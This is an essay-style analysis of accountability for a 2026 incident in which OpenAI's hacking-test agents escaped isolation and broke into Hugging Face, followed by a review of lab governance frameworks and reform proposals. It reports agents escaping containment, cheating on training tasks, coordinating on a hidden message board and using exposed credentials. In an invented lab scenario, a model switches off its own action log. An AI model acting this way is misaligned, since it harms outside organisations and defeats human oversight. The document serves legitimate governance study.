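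These warnings were mostly about outsiders, including foreign governments, getting hold of the company's secrets, whereas in July the company's own agents got out. The employees' complaints are weak evidence that executives could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. They are better evidence of the company's priorities, because a company that neglects one kind of security may well neglect another. However, the evidence comes from unnamed people, and two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

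OpenAI has also fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "telling". It would be telling if OpenAI fired them for their warnings, but the dismissals alone do not prove that it did.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning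 shot".

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the larger figure counts cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint further alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

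OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

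The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may name later. For now, the suit is close to the collective model of responsibility that Dennis Thompson criticized, because no executive has to answer for a particular decision.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though the state may count violations differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and those demands probably matter more than the penalties.

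Nguyen and colleagues list other ongoing inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. But by OpenAI's account, the model that drove the attack was for internal research, and the company never meant to release it. An inquiry focused on a bad product launch decision could therefore miss the decisions about how to run a test.

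### Rogue agents or bad management?

Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the agents as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, so the agents' actions resulted from human decisions. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did risk building the company's defence. Bonta similarly dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok".

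The reply is that nobody ordered or wanted the attack. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Intent can also matter in law. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime is knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

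Others worry that people will underestimate what the models did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack, and argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. This worry is reasonable, because a company that treats the incident as an ordinary security lapse may fix a few faults and overlook how well the agents found new ones.

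OpenAI's staff could stop the tests, and did so when they decided to. "Rogue" is therefore a worse word for the agents than "misaligned", because it suggests that they had escaped everyone's control. "Misaligned" means only that a system does things its developers did not intend, and bad management can produce such a system. A technical explanation of the agents' behavior would not excuse a manager who ran the tests without monitoring them.

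Investigating why the agents cheated has uncovered human decisions. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned high scores in training by cheating, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. It also found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which none of its models had ever solved, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI's employees had designed the training and chosen to keep running the tasks.

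But Nguyen and colleagues are right that the inquiry cannot end with the model. "The agents cheated" is as incomplete an explanation as "the pilots made an error". An agent is even easier to use as a moral crumple zone than a pilot, because it has no reputation to lose and no lawyer to contest the blame.

### Can the blame move to other companies?

OpenAI's technical report describes previously unknown flaws in the shared server's software, made by another company, JFrog. It also describes flaws at Hugging Face and passwords or similar credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Kwon advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites. These weaknesses may have made the break-ins easier, and their owners should fix them. But JFrog, Hugging Face and Services Australia did not decide to run the tests and could not stop them.

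California alleges that OpenAI had misconfigured the shared server. If so, JFrog bears less of the blame. OpenAI's own account gives the allegation some support, since the company acknowledges that the agents needed no software flaw to set up the first message board. They used access that OpenAI had given them.

In his reply, Pusateri spreads the blame across the whole industry. He has a point, because Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organizations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that misconfigured tests had led to breaches dating back to April. Several laboratories have had the problem, which suggests it is hard to avoid, but that does not excuse a laboratory for ignoring its own alerts.

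Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, too late to warn OpenAI. If Anthropic had discovered and reported them in April, OpenAI's staff might have taken the alert of 27 June more seriously. Similarly, in 1974, TWA's crews had not heard about United's near miss.

### Who could have stopped the tests?

OpenAI has not publicly named the people who made the decisions, and it describes some of them only by their jobs. The table lists what each group knew, what it could have done, and what is unclear from the public accounts.

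| Group | What they knew | What they could have done | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that noticed the activity in late May | An agent was using the message board, and there were instances of disallowed internet access | Warned the security team | Whether they did, and what answer they got |
| On-call responders on 27 June | A hacking test was behind the suspicious activity | Recommended stopping it | Whether they knew about the observations in May, or could stop a test themselves |
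| Leaders of the response on 5–7 July | Someone had gained administrator control of a server that the agents used | Kept the tests off until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour | Who approved the restart |
| Whoever chose to run the tests without reading the agents' reasoning | Models often cheat on tests, and these tests measured hacking | Switched the monitors on | Who this was, and whether the reason was cost, speed or oversight |
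| Senior executives | The general risks, and staff complaints about security | Required monitoring before any such test | Whether anyone told them about the alerts before 19 July |

Few people could have predicted in June that the agents would attack Hugging Face. Investigators later found that agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials in May, during other work, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. Another escape from isolation was much easier to foresee, because responders knew by 27 June that agents in a hacking test were using the research network in ways nobody had planned. By 5 July, the evidence included an administrator-level takeover. "Entirely foreseeable" is therefore probably too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, but about right for another escape.

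The restart on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, is the hardest decision to defend. Staff had dealt with the faults they knew about, which would often be enough in ordinary security work. But they had not worked out what the agents had been doing together, so they had little reason to think the repaired system would contain them. NASA had similarly explained each damaged O-ring and flown again. The people who wanted to restart should have had to show that the isolation would work, because it had just failed.

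OpenAI has since adopted a rule like this for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough in July.

The on-call staff are the easiest to blame, because the technical report attributes the 27 June advice to them. Its sentence about the restart, "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", doesn't mention who made the decision. The blog post uses "we restarted", which is hardly more specific. Neither account states which senior people approved the restart or what they had been told.

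Two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues note that METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how effective OpenAI's investigation was. The public account of management's decisions therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

The existing record supports the conclusion that some people at OpenAI had enough warning and power to keep the tests off, but it does not identify them. This fits the practical reading of the problem of many hands. California's lawsuit could reveal who they were, since a court can order OpenAI to produce e-mails and minutes from the days before the restart.

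## How do frontier AI laboratories assign responsibility for catastrophic risk, and what would improve it?

The large laboratories publish rules about who makes decisions, but these deal mainly with releasing a model. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The restart of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 was a decision about testing a model. If OpenAI's rules had settled in advance who could restart the tests, and OpenAI had published them, nobody would need a lawsuit to find out who did.

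The frameworks cover catastrophic risk but set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far below both thresholds.

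### Who decides at each laboratory

The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The last column describes the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company has since revised.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, who test for dangerous capabilities |
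| Who recommends? | No separate body. Staff, and usually outside experts, comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who submit a plan or a safety case |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | One of several internal councils |
| Who can block it? | Apparently either of those two, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, by reversing the decision. The Safety Advisory Group cannot | The council, by withholding approval |
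| What does the board see? | The decision, the report and the internal comments, usually after approval | Its safety committee can look into the process and ask for reports | The framework does not specify this |

Anthropic's arrangement makes it easiest to tell who is accountable for a decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, and both this officer and the chief executive must approve a Risk Report. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

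The people in the table matter more now than they did under Anthropic's original policy. In 2023 the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In other situations, these people have to judge whether to stop.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive can decide on a release without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay one by withholding it. The chair has the final say within the group, but OpenAI's leadership chooses the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms, so a chair who keeps recommending delay may be replaced the following year.

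The board's Safety and Security Committee is formally a stronger check. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee reviewed the company's safeguards for 90 days and listed independent governance first among its recommendations. But the committee can question a decision only if it knows there is a reason to.

Google DeepMind's framework names councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, rather than individuals or posts. A council can bring in more expertise than one executive, but an outsider told only that "the council approved it" would not know which members were in favour.

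OpenAI has been changing its system since the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. The day before, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Its governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes, so it matters whether that person still has a team.

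The latest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before OpenAI releases it. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. These are substantial improvements, but they do not fully settle who decides. Restarting a test does not move a model to a new stage, so these reviews might not have covered the July restart. OpenAI also says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who decides whether the group sees them.

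### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign the code must define who is responsible for these risks at every level, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The code divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that is presumed adequate, although companies can choose another.

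| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking what they do | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors |
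| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A board committee or another independent body |

The first row is the most useful because it makes the people who create the risk answerable for it, so the head of research cannot treat safety as another department's business. British regulators reasoned similarly when they left responsibility for a bank's AI with the executives who use it.

OpenAI's public documents are less specific about this requirement. The Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section that allocates responsibility names no individual post and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for decisions about deployment. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of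 what it has prepared for the EU, so the full version may be more precise.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law leaves each company to decide which executive is responsible for what.

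SB 53 does more for people who want to raise a concern. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But the channel is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a programmer on a product team who notices something alarming may not qualify.

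Illinois's law adds audits, which could show whether a company follows its framework. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Both measures could help outsiders find out who decided what, but the accord is voluntary and a court could not enforce it.

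A company can also rewrite the framework it has to follow. Anthropic's (2026) change log and the policy itself show five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Many of the changes were sensible clarifications, and one gave the Trust power to ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promises in a given month has to find out which ones were in force then.

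### Four proposals

The EU's division of labour closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large companies use to manage risk. Jonas Schuett proposed applying it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the managers who build and sell the product, and the second is the risk and compliance staff who support and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. The model is meant partly to expose risks that each department thinks another is handling.

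In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that senior managers might capture the auditors, and that the auditors might not be good enough to notice problems.

The parliamentary commission that led to Britain's regime for senior bankers concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and their risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. The three lines can therefore become another case of many hands unless someone in each line has a definite task.

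In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal regulation. It would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. Government examiners, working much like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks, would check whether the company follows the framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough.

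The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House draft bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would assess, among other things, the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its framework. The lead auditor would have to sign the results. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, whose lead partner would certify a report at least every six months.

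The draft's provisions on frameworks and audits would thus require naming more people at the auditors than at the company. The developer would have to name a contact for inquiries, but being the contact would not make someone responsible for the company's decisions. The company would pay the penalty for breaking the reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation per day.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice.

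thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four organizations seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

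Such messages could show who at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in the summer, and when they learned of it. An evaluator who can test the model but can't read such messages may learn a lot about the agents but very little about management.

### A release decision at an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory called Halden plans to release a model on 1 June. Its evaluators run the 12 tests listed in its safety framework and write a report. The safety lead condenses the report into a two-page recommendation, and the product head chooses the features and the launch date. The chief executive decides whether to release, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

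On 10 May the product head adds a feature that lets the model operate a customer's computer. The evaluators have already finished, so they never test the model with it. After the launch, criminals use the feature to break into a hospital's network.

The evaluators can reply that they ran every test on the list. The safety lead relied on their report, and the product head assumed that the safety team would test whatever it thought necessary. The chief executive saw 12 passes out of 12. Each of them could have asked another question, but nobody was assigned to check that the tests still fitted the product. If anyone deserves blame, it is probably the chief executive, who should have assigned someone to do it.

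OpenAI's rules partly cover this case. If the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, the Preparedness Framework applies to that model again, and the Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. But the group depends on the product head to mention the change.

Suppose instead that the tests are complete, but in 3 of 200 runs the model switched off the log of its own actions. An evaluator tells her manager, who suspects a bug in the test software and asks an engineer to look into it. The engineer has not finished when the report is due, so the manager leaves the result out. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day and it did this at the same rate, it would switch off the log 15,000 times a day.

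The evaluator reported what she saw, and the engineer was working on it. The safety lead, the chief executive and the committee did not know. The manager is the most likely person to blame, but his guess was reasonable, and Halden had no rule about unexplained results. Nobody above him is accountable for releasing a model with an open question about its behaviour, because the question never reached them.

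Halden could require the recommendation to list every unexplained result and the person working on it. As a different safeguard, Anthropic sends the internal comments to the chief executive along with the Risk Report, and shares the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees. An evaluator who received such a report could see that her result was missing. If Halden were in California, she could also use the anonymous channel, but the directors might not hear from her until the end of the quarter, after the launch.

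In a third version of the story, the safety lead does hear about the log and recommends a four-week delay. The product head objects that a competitor will launch on 3 June. The chief executive releases the model on time, and a week later tells the board committee that he "considered all safety concerns".

This time the chief executive is clearly answerable, because he knew about the warning and overruled it. But he can later point out that the committee raised no objection, and the committee can reply that nobody told it about the recommendation. Before the launch, nobody with the power to reverse his decision knew that he had overruled the warning. The table compares how far each proposal would help in the three cases.

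| Proposal | The test not done | The warning not passed on | The warning overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer | Yes, if the officer must confirm that the tests match the product | In part. The officer has to ask, but still relies on what staff report | Only if the officer can hold up the release |
| Internal audit | Yes, if the auditors look before the launch | In part. The evaluator could go to them directly | It can alert the board but cannot stop the launch |
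| Embedded evaluators | Only if the new feature is within their remit | Yes, if they see the raw results or can talk to the evaluator | No, although they may publish what they found |
| A yearly outside audit | Usually too late | Usually too late | Usually too late, but it may establish who overruled whom |
| A halt until a dispute is resolved | No, since nobody has objected | No, since the objection never arrived | Yes |

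The last row comes from ARI, which suggests that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they have settled it. As with engineers' doubts, the burden of proof would fall on those who want to go ahead. The rule would have stopped the chief executive in the third case, but it can't help with a danger that nobody has mentioned.

No single proposal covers all three failures, but Halden could largely address them by having a named officer sign a one-page record before each launch. The record would state which version the evaluators tested, which results remain unexplained and who disagrees with the release. The officer would send it to the board committee before the launch, so that the committee could not later say it had not known.

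### Officers who cannot say no

ARI's plan would give the named officer responsibility for the framework, but it does not specify whether the officer could stop a release. At Halden, the job would probably go to the safety lead. If the chief executive overruled her and the model did serious harm, her name would be the one in the public document. She would be in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she had opposed.

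The word "empowerment" in the FRONTIER Act draft is valuable because it would let an auditor report that Halden had named an officer but given her no staff, no budget and no say over launches. Aviation rules go further and require an accountable executive to have such powers. The EU's code does something similar by giving ownership of the risk to the executives who run research and products.

A permanent veto would have its own drawbacks. One very cautious officer could block a release for months, including one that fixed a dangerous fault in an older model. The chief executive might also respond by appointing someone who never used the veto.

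A temporary hold seems better. Halden's officer could stop a launch for 14 days while the board committee heard from her and the chief executive and decided whether to proceed. The chief executive would have to explain why the release was safe enough, rather than the officer having to prove that it was dangerous. If the committee alone could dismiss her, she could use the hold without risking her job each time. The committee members would have to answer for their decision, and they might not want that responsibility.

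### Auditors who depend on the laboratory

Under the FRONTIER Act draft, the developer would choose and pay its yearly auditor. The bill would forbid each from having a financial interest in the other and forbid the developer from tying the fee to the results. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as did the agencies that rated banks' securities.

ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks there is no healthy market for private verifiers yet. If such a market develops, each laboratory would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This would make the auditors less dependent on the laboratory, but the government would need people who understand frontier models well enough to question those who build them. NASA had trouble questioning Boeing about Starliner because it didn't know enough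 about the spacecraft.

Anthropic sets a fairly demanding standard for outside reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and need the Trust's approval. But the policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report leaves out important information and covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, review is optional unless the Trust asks for one.

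The evaluators embedded at OpenAI depend on the company in a different way. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to remove confidential information from a report but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is a useful protection because readers can at least see that something is missing.

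An independent auditor can miss a failure by checking only whether people followed procedures. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review does not focus on whether they worked. A similar review of Halden's first failure would find that the evaluators had run all 12 tests and that everyone had complied. The auditor would have to ask whether the list of tests was adequate to discover the missing one. ARI treats adequacy as a separate judgment and would never leave it to private verifiers.

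### Too much power at the top

A laboratory can largely solve the problem of many hands by giving one person the final decision. If the chief executive approves every launch, everyone knows whom to ask. But a chief executive who also appoints the safety lead and briefs the board can discourage a warning before it becomes a formal objection. At Halden, the committee can reverse a decision, but that power is of little use if the committee hears only the chief executive's version of events.

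The chief executive could also be a source of the risk. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic argues that once AI can largely automate research, companies will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on model use. This is an unusual recommendation for a company to make about its own top job, but a sensible one, because a person with unrestricted access to a model that can hack or help design weapons could do harm without releasing it. Anthropic does not promise to meet all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

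More approvals are not always better, though, because each person may rely on the others to have read the full report. Giving each approver a different question would help. The officer could confirm that the tests match the product, the chief executive could explain why the benefits justify the risk, and the committee could decide whether anyone has answered the objections.

Government power needs limits as well. ARI would let senior officials halt a model's development or release in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The officials would hold named offices, so it would be clear who had to justify the order to the judge.

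### Work that no person has checked

All of these proposals assume that somebody at the laboratory understands the evidence, which AI systems increasingly produce. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated environments and uses the results to judge whether the isolation works. Anthropic plans to have AI search the records of its own development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by other AI systems.

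This is reasonable, because no group of people could review everything that thousands of agents do. But suppose Halden's evaluators now supervise an AI system that runs the tests and writes 400 short reports. A person reads 20 of them, chosen at random, and signs off on the whole set. If four of the reports contain a serious error, she has about a 19% chance of reading at least one of them. She would have to read 175 reports to raise that chance to 90%.

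The errors may not be random either. Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being capable of deceiving people and manipulating evidence. A system hiding something would put it where people seldom look. Using a second AI system to check the first would help only if the second did not have the same weakness.

If something goes wrong, the evaluator can say that the AI wrote the report, and her manager can say that she signed it. The AI cannot usefully be blamed, so the laboratory should record who decided that 20 reports were enough, and that person should answer for the decision. Halden could also choose the reports by what is at stake instead of at random. If a wrong result on one test could lead the company to release a model that helps people make weapons, a person should repeat that test.

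Her signature should cover only what she has checked. "I read 20 of the 400 reports and repeated two of the tests" is less reassuring than "All tests passed", but the chief executive and the board committee would know, before deciding, how much of the evidence a person had seen.
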